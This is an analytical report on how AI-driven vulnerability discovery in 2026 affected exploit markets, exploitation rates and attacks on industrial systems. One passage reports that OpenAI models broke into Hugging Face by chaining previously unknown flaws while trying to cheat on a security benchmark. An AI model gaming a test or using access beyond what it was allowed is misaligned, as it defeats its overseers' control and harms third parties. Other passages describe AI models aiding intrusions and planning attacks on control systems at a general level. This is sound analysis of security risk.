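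d'Antoine thinks AI has already changed what sellers have to offer. She uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that someone else will probably find the same flaw soon. For a short time a half-day is as useful as any other zero-day. Its owner has to use it quickly, however, and has to assume that rivals and the maker's own security team are close behind.

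She expects the most popular products to be affected most. She writes that many of the best researchers now work for AI companies, which train their models on important and widely used software. Buyers may come to believe that AI can produce all the exploits they need, and two buyers may end up with the same exploit. She thinks the days of exploits that one expert builds by hand are "dead or numbered".

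d'Antoine gives little evidence for her conclusion. She points to the steep rise in publicly disclosed flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the monthly number had doubled in 2026. But d'Antoine accepts that such counts don't correspond neatly to useful exploits, and she gives no measured exploit lifetimes or sale prices. Her advice that customers should act faster and work more closely with industry would also benefit a company like hers.

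Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, takes the opposite view of the market. He writes for AISLE, which sells an AI service that it promises will find flaws other tools miss. He agrees that AI has made easy flaws nearly worthless to a seller, because everyone who asks the same few models the same question gets the same flaws, so none is exclusive. But he argues that the hardest flaws have become more valuable, citing a rise in the top advertised price from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million now.

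The dates undermine this argument. The $9 million offer and the $5–7 million offers for iPhones come from Crowdfense's 2024 list. *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, from TrendAI, another security vendor, surveyed public price lists in early 2026 and still used the 2024 list for Crowdfense. Vlcek's last data point therefore predates the AI models that the dispute is about. It can show that older automated tools didn't bring down the top price, but not the effect of AI in 2026.

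Recent results also cast some doubt on how far out of reach the hardest flaws are. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit chain from three Chrome flaws in six days, as The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has since fixed all three. Vlcek himself lists Chrome among the targets for which exploits remain expensive. The $250,000 in the headline isn't a confirmed sale, and XBOW's researchers were specialists, but AI still helped them produce a chain that combines several secrets.

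Vlcek has a better argument, based on AISLE's comparisons of different flaw-finding systems. He reports that when the systems examined the same code, their lists of flaws barely overlapped. If that is generally true, two attackers with different AI tools may seldom find the same flaw, and a flaw could stay secret even in heavily searched software. But the comparisons are AISLE's own, and the company benefits from a small overlap, which gives customers a reason to buy another tool.

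The two authors disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect a flaw that any public model can find to lose its exclusivity almost at once. They disagree about how many valuable flaws those models can't find, and for how long. d'Antoine's account seems more likely for flaws that a standard search with a public model finds. For the hardest targets, neither author has the necessary data on actual exploit sales and lifetimes from 2026.

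### What criminals advertise

More recent data come from underground forums, which are a different market. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company that sells threat intelligence, studied adverts for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32 percent of the adverts offered exploits for Microsoft products, 15 percent for the website software WordPress (mostly for third-party add-ons), and 7 percent for Linux. It gives 7 percent for the network equipment maker Fortinet, while CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) gives 8 percent from the same study.

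About a third of the adverts were for exploits that let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine. Another 27 percent were for exploits that give an attacker fuller control of a machine they have already entered. Some deals closed in less than six hours, which is consistent with both sellers and buyers worrying that the secret won't last.

According to CNews' headline, 77 percent of the advertised flaws never received a public description. This could mean that most of them stayed secret, or that many never existed, since nobody outside the deal can check and BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. Flaws advertised in September or October had also had little time to become public.

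Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the study's adverts that their exploit worked on current versions of the software. This is another reason for doubt, because a real zero-day is unpatched and should normally work on the current version. Some sellers may have left out the claim even though it was true, but that would be odd when asking for a high price.

Neither report gives the total number of adverts, so these percentages can't show whether AI has increased the supply. An earlier study by Kaspersky, which sells monitoring of the same forums, covered 2023 and 2024 and described the market as stable overall. One seller in that period asked nearly $2 million for a supposed flaw in Microsoft Outlook. Zerodium's advertised maximum for Outlook in 2019 was $400,000, so either the price had risen nearly fivefold or the seller was asking more than buyers would pay.

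### What else a price includes

An exploit's price covers several things, and secrecy is only one of them. The millions that people pay for secret exploits therefore don't by themselves show that a lack of secrets is what holds attackers back. Ablon and Bogart's finding that labour explains little of the price seems to support that inference, but it doesn't separate secrecy from the other things the price covers.

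*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) treats an exploit's value as the expected payoff from the access it gives, minus the costs of getting and keeping that access. Those costs include finding the flaw, combining it with others and maintaining the exploit, as well as the risk of exposure and the loss of value over time. Ellis founded Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes in which software makers pay people to report flaws, so he too has a stake in how people value them.

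Keeping an exploit working takes continuing skill, because an ordinary software update can break it without fixing the flaw. The Russian broker agreed to pay Williams for support as well as for the tools. In Ellis's account, a government buyer is paying for access that someone maintains. If AI takes over much of this maintenance, the price could fall even if the secret stays just as scarce.

Prices also depend on reliability and trust. Virus Bulletin lists the seller's reputation, the type of exploit and how common the affected system is among the factors that determine a price. Legal risk can raise the price, because a seller who might spend seven years in prison will want more money, but sanctions may lower it by driving away buyers.

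Even if an exploit's price reflected only its secrecy, a high price would not show that the scarcity of secret exploits is the main limit on harm. High prices for phone exploits show that some buyers, mainly governments, badly want covert access to particular people's phones. An extortionist has other ways to get in. Ellis observes that a ransomware criminal is buying access and doesn't care whether it comes from a password, an N-day or a zero-day.

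Prices are also a poor guide to harm. TrendAI found that a defunct Chinese programme paid much less for flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls and remote-access equipment between a company's network and the internet, than for flaws in computers and phones. Yet Vlcek writes that flaws in edge devices are the most dangerous kind for a typical company, and that criminals concentrate on them. He adds that some of the most damaging flaws of the past decade were technically ordinary. Criminals used one of them, in the file-transfer program MOVEit, to break into thousands of organisations. Cheap secrets can therefore do great damage, and we can infer little from the $9 million offers about whether a shortage of secrets would prevent it.

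### What price changes could show

Changes in exploit prices as AI makes skill more widely available would be more informative than a high price at any one time. If attackers need both skill and a secret, wider access to skill lets more people use each secret, so demand for secrets and their prices should rise. If AI also finds the secrets, supply grows and prices should fall. Both could happen at once, so a steady price might result from two large changes that offset each other.

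A short-lived secret, such as a half-day, is worth less than a longer-lived one, even if it is just as hard to find. Suppose covert access to some system is worth $10,000 a month to a buyer and sellers can charge the full value. Ignoring interest, an exploit expected to last 83 months, RAND's average of 6.9 years, sells for $830,000, while one expected to last a month sells for $10,000. The second exploit's price is almost 99 percent lower, but access is no cheaper. A buyer who wants a year of it needs twelve such exploits in a row and pays $120,000, which is still $10,000 a month.

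For this reason, the most useful figure would be the price of a month of secret access to the same target. If that price fell sharply while sales rose, AI would probably be supplying the secrets, and their scarcity would be a weak limit on harm. If the price rose while skill became cheaper and sales did not increase, that would be much better evidence that scarcity limits harm. If price and sales both rose, that would suggest only that demand had grown. These comparisons require the target's defences to stay about the same, since a better-protected phone also costs more to attack.

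Comparing the prices of exploits for secret and public flaws would also help. Cheaper exploit-writing should lower both prices, so if only exploits for public flaws get cheaper, buyers of the others are paying mainly for the secret. A smaller premium for exclusive rights, or a larger share of the payment held back for later months, would suggest that buyers no longer expect secrets to last. Brokers are unlikely to publish such terms, but companies that monitor criminal forums could publish the number of adverts and the asking prices for the same kind of exploit each year, though asking prices may differ from what buyers pay.

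## What happened to attacks when AI made software flaws easier to find

In 2026, AI systems began finding software flaws much faster than people had. This change provides better evidence than exploit prices, which can't show whether attackers would do more harm if hidden flaws were easier to find. It was close to a natural experiment, because researchers can compare attacks before and after a change that nobody made for research. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, attacks should have risen once many more were found.

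Attackers used more flaws in 2026, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in flaws found. AI-assisted attacks then rose in the autumn, apparently through weaknesses that were not new. The comparison is imperfect because many of the newly found flaws went to the people who fix software, and counts of published flaws don't include those that attackers keep secret.

### The jump in newly found flaws

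In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its latest internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic delayed the release because it feared people would use the model to attack flaws before anyone had patched them, according to a Fortune newsletter quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. It then gave limited access so that defenders could fix long-standing flaws first. Anthropic's programme for finding such flaws is called Project Glasswing. Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled similar efforts in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

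A Google executive had warned in April of a risk in this approach. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but thought the transition would create "a critical window of risk".

The number of published flaws then rose steeply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts flaws rated high or critical in the CVE list, the public register of disclosed flaws. It includes only those reported by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The count reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Microsoft's monthly security update alone fixed 206 flaws in June and 622 in July, each a record at the time.

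AI probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Epoch AI points out that interest in looking for flaws also grew, and that organisations revise severity ratings after publication. Disclosures were already rising before 2026, but a fivefold jump within a few months is much faster than the earlier growth. The published figures also leave out flaws that have been found but not disclosed, and Anthropic says Glasswing has found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

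### Exploitation in the first half of the year

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tested whether attackers were using more flaws as a result. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits and keeps its own catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report attacks on at least one of the flaws. One was VulnCheck itself, which puts real vulnerable machines online and watches who attacks them.

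VulnCheck added 495 flaws to the catalogue in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025.

Garrity also reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent, and the number exploited within a month stayed about the same. The drop in the median must therefore come mainly from flaws that were a few months old. Attackers may have become faster at exploiting those, or there may have been more recent flaws to attack, which would lower the median even if no attacker worked faster.

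Garrity also looked at flaws that AI helped to find. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from a research initiative at Berkeley, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. He compared this with 1.4 percent for all flaws and concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 percent is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age, including very old ones, divided by the number of flaws published in the half-year (an implied total of about 35,000). In the PDF edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), only 347 of the 495 exploited flaws were less than about a year old, so attackers had used at most 1 percent of the flaws published in those six months. At that rate we would expect 10 or 11 exploited flaws among 1,061, and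 the 14 observed could easily be due to chance. Still, AI-found flaws may have attracted somewhat more attacks than Garrity's comparison suggests.

Garrity is most sceptical about Glasswing. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May. He could trace 126 of them to published flaws, and only one of those to a real attack. Anthropic had not updated its public ledger since launch, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Garrity concludes that the hype about AI flaw-finding exceeds the evidence, but he accepts that the risk is real.

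That conclusion goes too far. If Glasswing works as intended, defenders fix flaws before attackers learn of them, and almost nobody exploits them. We would therefore expect a result like one exploited flaw out of 126 whether Glasswing had succeeded or the flaws were not worth exploiting.

### Google's count to August

Garrity's study ends in June, before the largest monthly totals. The latest published count of exploited flaws appears to be in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The group counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6.

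This looks very different from VulnCheck's 10 percent. Google's count is much smaller, which suggests a stricter standard for inclusion, and it compares against the whole of 2025 rather than the second half. It also includes July and August. If most of the increase happened in those two months, both counts could be right, but the published totals don't show when it happened.

| What was counted | Before | In 2026 |
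|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws published per month (Epoch AI) | about 490, the record before April | about 2,500 in July |
| Newly exploited flaws per half-year (Garrity) | about 450, second half of 2025 | 495, first half |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | 10.6 in 2025 | 17.6, January to August |
| Zero-days exploited per month (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | 8 in 2025 | 11, January to August |
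| High-risk flaws exploited per month (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | 2.3 in 2025 | 9.4, January to August |

Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that Google's researchers attribute the increase to fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than discover new flaws. A patch shows what the maker changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. If they are right, AI mainly helps attackers turn public knowledge into working attacks.

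The group's figures support this only in part. Exploited flaws rose by about 7 a month, and zero-days account for about 3 of those 7, so N-days made up a bit more than half of the growth. Zero-day use, which requires private knowledge, still rose by more than a third. That increase is consistent with AI making hidden flaws less scarce for attackers, but better detection could also explain it.

When AI helps defenders find a software flaw, making the flaw public can also help attackers. In February, for example, a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software became public after an AI research agent called Hacktron found it. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days and five more within a week. Some attackers used it before some owners had protected their systems.

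AI-found flaws also tend to be more serious. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers attribute this largely to research programmes directing AI to examine important systems. They also say public data undercounts AI finds, because the CVE list has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing anything.

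### The first known criminal zero-day made with AI

The counts above don't show whether criminals had used AI to find a hidden flaw. In May 2026 Google described what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the first confirmed case. A criminal group had a working exploit for a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, and planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many systems make after a password. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch, and the mass attack apparently never happened. The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too.

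Google had "high confidence" that AI helped both find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google based this on the code, which had too much explanation, patterns common in AI-written programs and a made-up severity rating. These are good signs that AI wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

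If Google is right on both points, AI gave this group a piece of private knowledge, which is the possibility that most threatens the claim. But according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the group already had a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation. So this is a case of AI helping experienced criminals, and we can't infer from it what an unskilled person could have done with the same model.

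In late July OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Nobody had told the models about those flaws. The incident shows that the best AI systems can find unknown flaws on their own and use them against a real target, though it doesn't show that criminals can do the same with the models available to them.

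### The rise in the autumn

For most of the year, officials saw many patches but no matching wave of attacks, and this was still true on September 22, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 3, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had just fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

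Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes attackers who take AI software built for authorised security testing and run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's findings. The attacks are faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person's, but also noisy and easy to detect. Most important for the claim, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw.

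The two November statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The earlier one compares exploitation with the large number of newly found software flaws. The later one covers every kind of AI-assisted attack, including those that get in through a forgotten access key or an unprotected service. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in attacks overall, if already active criminals switch to AI tools. The NCSC gave no figures that would settle this.

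Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counts all reports from businesses that have lost personal data through unauthorised access, and gives monthly figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The number rose gradually from 166 in April to 303 in September. Then 830 reports arrived in the first 16 days of October, an increase from about 10 a day to 52. Japanese businesses filed 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

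The number of break-ins probably rose by less than that. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds another company's customer data, both companies may file a report, so a single break-in at a large contractor could add hundreds of reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 break-in at one customer-data service that exposed data from about 2,200 companies. That attack came too late to affect the October figures, but an earlier one like it could have. In a separate survey, which counts cases differently, a research firm found that 52 of November's 237 breaches came through outsourced services, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

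The Japanese figures also don't record how the attackers got in or what tools they used. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, describes many of the attacks as AI-powered. The timing fits the British account, but the regulator's data can't confirm it.

American agencies reported something similar but gave no figures. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) The FBI describes a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, and that the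 FBI named no victims and announced no arrests.

### Why attacks did not keep pace with new flaws

The simplest explanation is that old flaws were already enough for most attackers. Owners patch so slowly that old flaws stay useful for a long time. About 30 percent of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue had been public for more than a year, and 11 percent for more than four. These figures understate the use of old flaws, because the catalogue records only when attackers first used each one. A flaw that criminals have used every week since 2022 adds nothing to the figures for 2026.

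This would also explain what happened in the autumn. An attacker who already knows plenty of ways in still has to try them on thousands of systems, notice which ones work and follow up. AI can do that work cheaply. Harm can then rise a lot without anyone learning a new secret, which counts against the idea that scarce private knowledge will limit it. The explanation doesn't cover every attacker, however. Some were using those 11 zero-days a month, and presumably had a reason to prefer them to free alternatives.

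Exploitation may also have risen only slightly because the new flaws were revealed mainly to defenders. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and the flaw-finding programmes tell software makers before they tell the public. Attackers' supply of hidden flaws may therefore not have grown much in the first half of the year, and may even have shrunk if defenders fixed flaws that some attackers had been keeping for themselves. If so, the small rise in exploitation is almost no guide to what would happen if attackers had the same tools.

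The defenders' head start looks temporary. The Singapore Consensus estimates that downloadable models lag 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones. If the same lag holds for flaw-finding, models as good as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 will become free to download sometime between July 2026 and April 2027. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also doubts that defenders will stay ahead in the short term. He argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences will struggle to keep up.

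Timing may also explain some of the gap. The large flaw-finding programmes began in April and May, so none ran for the whole period Garrity studied. Half of the flaws that attackers use take more than 80 days after publication to show up as exploited. For a flaw published in mid-July, those 80 days ended in early October, after Google's count had stopped. Garrity warns that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure. But delay alone can't explain the British findings, because attacks that caught up with the summer's discoveries would have used new weaknesses.

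The counts may also miss flaws that attackers find and use without being caught, as Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges about its own count. An attacker who used a hidden flaw against thousands of companies probably wouldn't escape notice for years, as a spy who used one against a few people might. Undetected flaws are therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a wave of mass attacks, but AI could have greatly increased espionage without the increase appearing in any of these figures.

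For ordinary crime, the best-supported explanation seems to me to be that old flaws suffice, because only it predicts a rise in attacks without new weaknesses. The defenders' head start and the delay are both plausible explanations for why exploitation increased only slightly up to June, and the figures aren't enough to separate them. None of this tests whether a shortage of hidden flaws limits attacks on well-defended targets, where old flaws mostly don't work.

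### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, and organisations already hold much of the data needed to check.

| Explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Old flaws are enough | How attackers got in, month by month, with the age of any flaw they used | Attacks rise while the share using new flaws stays flat or falls |
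| Defenders got the finds first | Patch dates and first attacks for AI-found flaws, before and after similar models become free to download | Few attacks before the patch at first, then more once attackers have the models |
| Exploitation lags disclosure | Share of flaws exploited 30, 90 and 180 days after publication, for each month's flaws | The summer's flaws start slowly but reach the usual share later |
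| Attackers use secret finds | Searches of old network records for use of a flaw before anyone disclosed it | Many newly disclosed flaws turn out to have earlier victims |

VulnCheck could probably publish the figures on delay now, since it already groups exploited flaws by publication date. It would have to compare flaws of similar severity. Otherwise, a large number of minor flaws that nobody would bother to attack could lower the share of flaws that are exploited, which would look like a lasting drop in exploitation.

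Anthropic could help estimate how many flaws attackers have secretly found, because it knows of thousands that it has not published. Once software makers have patched them, security companies could search their stored records for earlier attacks that used the same flaws. If attackers had already been using many of them, AI would have been uncovering secrets that attackers held. If attackers had used almost none, they had either not found those flaws or not needed them, and researchers would need records of how attackers did get in to tell which.

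Those records would have to come from national agencies and the companies that investigate breaches. They should show the number of victims as well as the number of flaws, because one flaw can expose thousands of organisations. They should also list separately the break-ins that used no software flaw, such as those with a stolen password, because finding more flaws would not help an attacker who can already log in.

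## Attacks that needed inside information about their target

Anyone can search for a hidden flaw in a program they run on their own computer, but facts about one organisation's systems are harder to get. Within computing, scarce private knowledge is most likely to limit harm from attacks on industrial equipment, where attackers seem to need the most inside information. It matters much less for attacks on ordinary companies, because criminals sell access to those cheaply.

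### Knowing the plant

Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on industrial control systems. Many of these are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that start pumps or open valves. Someone who takes over a controller still has to find out what it controls. Without that knowledge, they can turn equipment off at random but can't cause a specific kind of damage on purpose.

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) call this knowledge "process comprehension" in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They argue that an attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the target's specific process, however easy it was to break in.

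The standard example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It exploited four zero-day vulnerabilities in Windows and had infected roughly 100,000 computers by September 2010, but it did damage only where it found equipment arranged like the equipment at Natanz. Analysts at the security company Symantec who took the program apart concluded that its makers would have needed the plant's design documents, perhaps from an insider or an earlier theft. The analysts estimated that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months.

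Stuxnet depended on private knowledge of both Windows flaws and the Natanz plant, but only the first was much use to anyone else once the malware became public. Criminals used one of the Windows exploits for years afterwards. The code written for Natanz had no direct use against another plant, although it showed that such an attack was possible.

### Volt Typhoon's long stays

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has spent years collecting this kind of information. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, describes break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group studied each organisation's network, security and key staff before breaking in, and kept studying them afterwards.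 It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case, the group reached a control system and was in a position to reach a second.

The agencies think the group is preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The Record quotes their account of one theft, in which the group took diagrams and documents about control systems and electrical switching equipment. The agencies called such data "crucial for understanding and potentially impacting critical infrastructure systems".

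Even small utilities have been targets, including the public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies power to two towns. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that Volt Typhoon was inside its network from February to November 2023. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, says in its case study *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* that the intruders broke in to collect data on those systems. Dragos told SecurityWeek that they wanted operating procedures and data on the grid's physical layout, which would show them where to attack later.

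It is less clear how often the group steals such documents. Dragos says the group took maps of energy systems in many other cases, but the US agencies' own observations matched industry reports that it usually looks around and takes no data beyond passwords. Both accounts may be right about different victims, and intruders can learn a lot by looking.

These cases show that a well-resourced group thinks plant information is worth years of effort. They don't show how much of it an attack requires, because nobody has reported Volt Typhoon using what it collected to disrupt a plant. We also can't infer from the group's five years of access how long it takes to learn how a plant works. If the group is waiting for a war, it would stay long after it had learned enough.

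### What AI-assisted intruders have managed so far

An intruder using AI recently got close to industrial equipment and then failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations and steal large amounts of government data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious programs that AI wrote.

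The intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. Claude identified a server on the utility's office network as a gateway to the industrial systems within hours of gaining access to that network. It then read the manufacturer's manuals and tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the industrial systems.

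AI did supply some target-specific information here. It couldn't have identified the important server from outside, but once the intruder was in, the AI found it much faster than a person normally would. A password then stopped the intruder. Some of the guesses were manufacturers' defaults, so the intruder might well have got past a more careless utility's login. Even then, the intruder would have had to learn what the equipment did before causing any particular kind of damage.

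In another case, AI probably made up the information its user lacked. ZionSiphon is malware, apparently written with a language model, that was meant to sabotage Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* dismisses the threat, which some reports treated as serious when the malware became public in April 2026. The malware was supposed to recognise a desalination plant by the names of software and files on its computers, but all the names it looked for were fictional, probably guesses by the model. Dragos estimates that a working version would take months of research on the specific victim, and probably a break-in to collect the facts.

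This supports the claim less than it appears to, because whoever wrote ZionSiphon also lacked general skill. Dragos found errors in the ordinary parts of the malware too, such as the code meant to spread it. Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, agrees in its report *ZionSiphon* that the malware shows too little knowledge of real plants, and suggests that it may have been an experiment or demonstration. A better test would be a competent attacker who failed only for lack of plant details.

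CyberScoop's *Dragos* reports that the company Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that can threaten industrial control systems. So few samples since Stuxnet could mean that plant knowledge is a bottleneck, but it could also mean that few people want to attack plants or that attackers don't need special malware.

The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems when somebody else supplied the information, as Sabin (2026) reports for Axios in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. In 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9 and 31.9 percent of the time. The best foreign model with downloadable weights reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Frenos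 didn't name the models, and its co-founder thinks its fairly simple set-up held them back.

The models received much of the private knowledge about their targets, so Frenos measured their general skill. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that passes a test may fail at a real plant. Still, if the best models can usually turn plant information into a plan, stolen documents are worth more than when only a few specialists could use them, as the multiplying model of skill and private knowledge predicts.

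### Disruption without knowing the plant

In the summer of 2026, attackers disrupted American water utilities without needing inside documents. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted in July. The attackers found controllers that anyone could reach over the internet and locked the operators out. CISA reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods.

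The effects varied, largely by luck. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among them, and explains that the impact depended on what each device did and whether staff could switch to manual control. Dragos' *Water Under Attack* reports that operators in Minnesota couldn't see or control their systems, but the attackers stole no data and contaminated no water.

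The Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. The worst was in Georgia, where attackers shut down a pump station and water pressure fell. The think tank rated that attack medium and the rest lower.

So one attack in 55 did more than minor harm. That supports the claim for attackers who want a particular result at a particular plant. It is less reassuring about attackers who only want to cause disruption somewhere, because AI can let them make many attempts with little effort, and even if only one in 55 does more than minor harm, the total number that do could be large.

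Private information about one target may also apply to others. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar networks because outside contractors had set them up. An attacker who learns how a contractor arranges equipment at one utility may therefore be able to use that knowledge against many of the contractor's other customers.

It is unclear whether AI played any part in these attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, connects them to an official warning about an AI-written attack tool, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). That warning concerns Siemens controllers, but the FBI had seen the water attacks only on Rockwell controllers and doesn't mention AI. The notices don't establish whether the two campaigns are related.

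In their Siemens warning, the NSA and four other agencies say the attackers had AI write their tools from public material, which greatly reduced the expertise they needed to get in. The agencies think the attackers are now gathering private knowledge about each site by reading data from its controllers, so that they understand the site before trying to disrupt it.

Experts told Sabin that attackers once had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could attack it, and that AI now shortens that work. But a manual covers every device of that model, so an attacker can't learn from it which pump a given utility has connected to its device.

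### Passwords, purchased access and insiders

Most criminals need a way into an office network rather than drawings, and a working password is often enough. In the Verizon figures that Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in with stolen or abused credentials slightly more often than through software flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found the reverse in its 2025 report, where stolen credentials accounted for 16 percent and exploits for 33 percent. The two companies see different victims, so neither company's figures hold for break-ins in general.

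Purchased access is harder to count. Criminals called access brokers break into organisations and sell that access to others. An investigator who traces such an attack to its start may record the stolen password or software exploit that the broker used, and the sale may leave no trace on the victim's network.

The asking prices are low. A 2025 report by the security company Rapid7 found that brokers' adverts on criminal forums asked for about $2,700 on average, and nearly 40 percent of the offers were between $500 and $1,000. In Virus Bulletin's comparison, the cheapest exploit for a secret flaw cost $60,000, and the zero-day brokers who supply governments advertise far higher prices.

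A password is private knowledge, but it is one of the cheapest inputs an attacker can buy. For most organisations, then, private knowledge was not scarce even before AI made skill easy to acquire. If an extortionist can buy access for $1,000 but used to need skilled partners to exploit it, the bottleneck was a lack of skill, which AI removes.

The market for network access is much less useful to someone who has already chosen a victim. If brokers offer access to one organisation in every thousand, an attacker who wants to damage a particular power station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it for sale. Even then, the seller will probably be offering access to the office network and know nothing about the turbines.

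Even so, attackers can cause physical disruption without reaching the industrial side. In April 2021 criminals used one leaked password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. In May they locked computers on the business side, which they could do without knowing how the pipeline worked, and the company itself stopped the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

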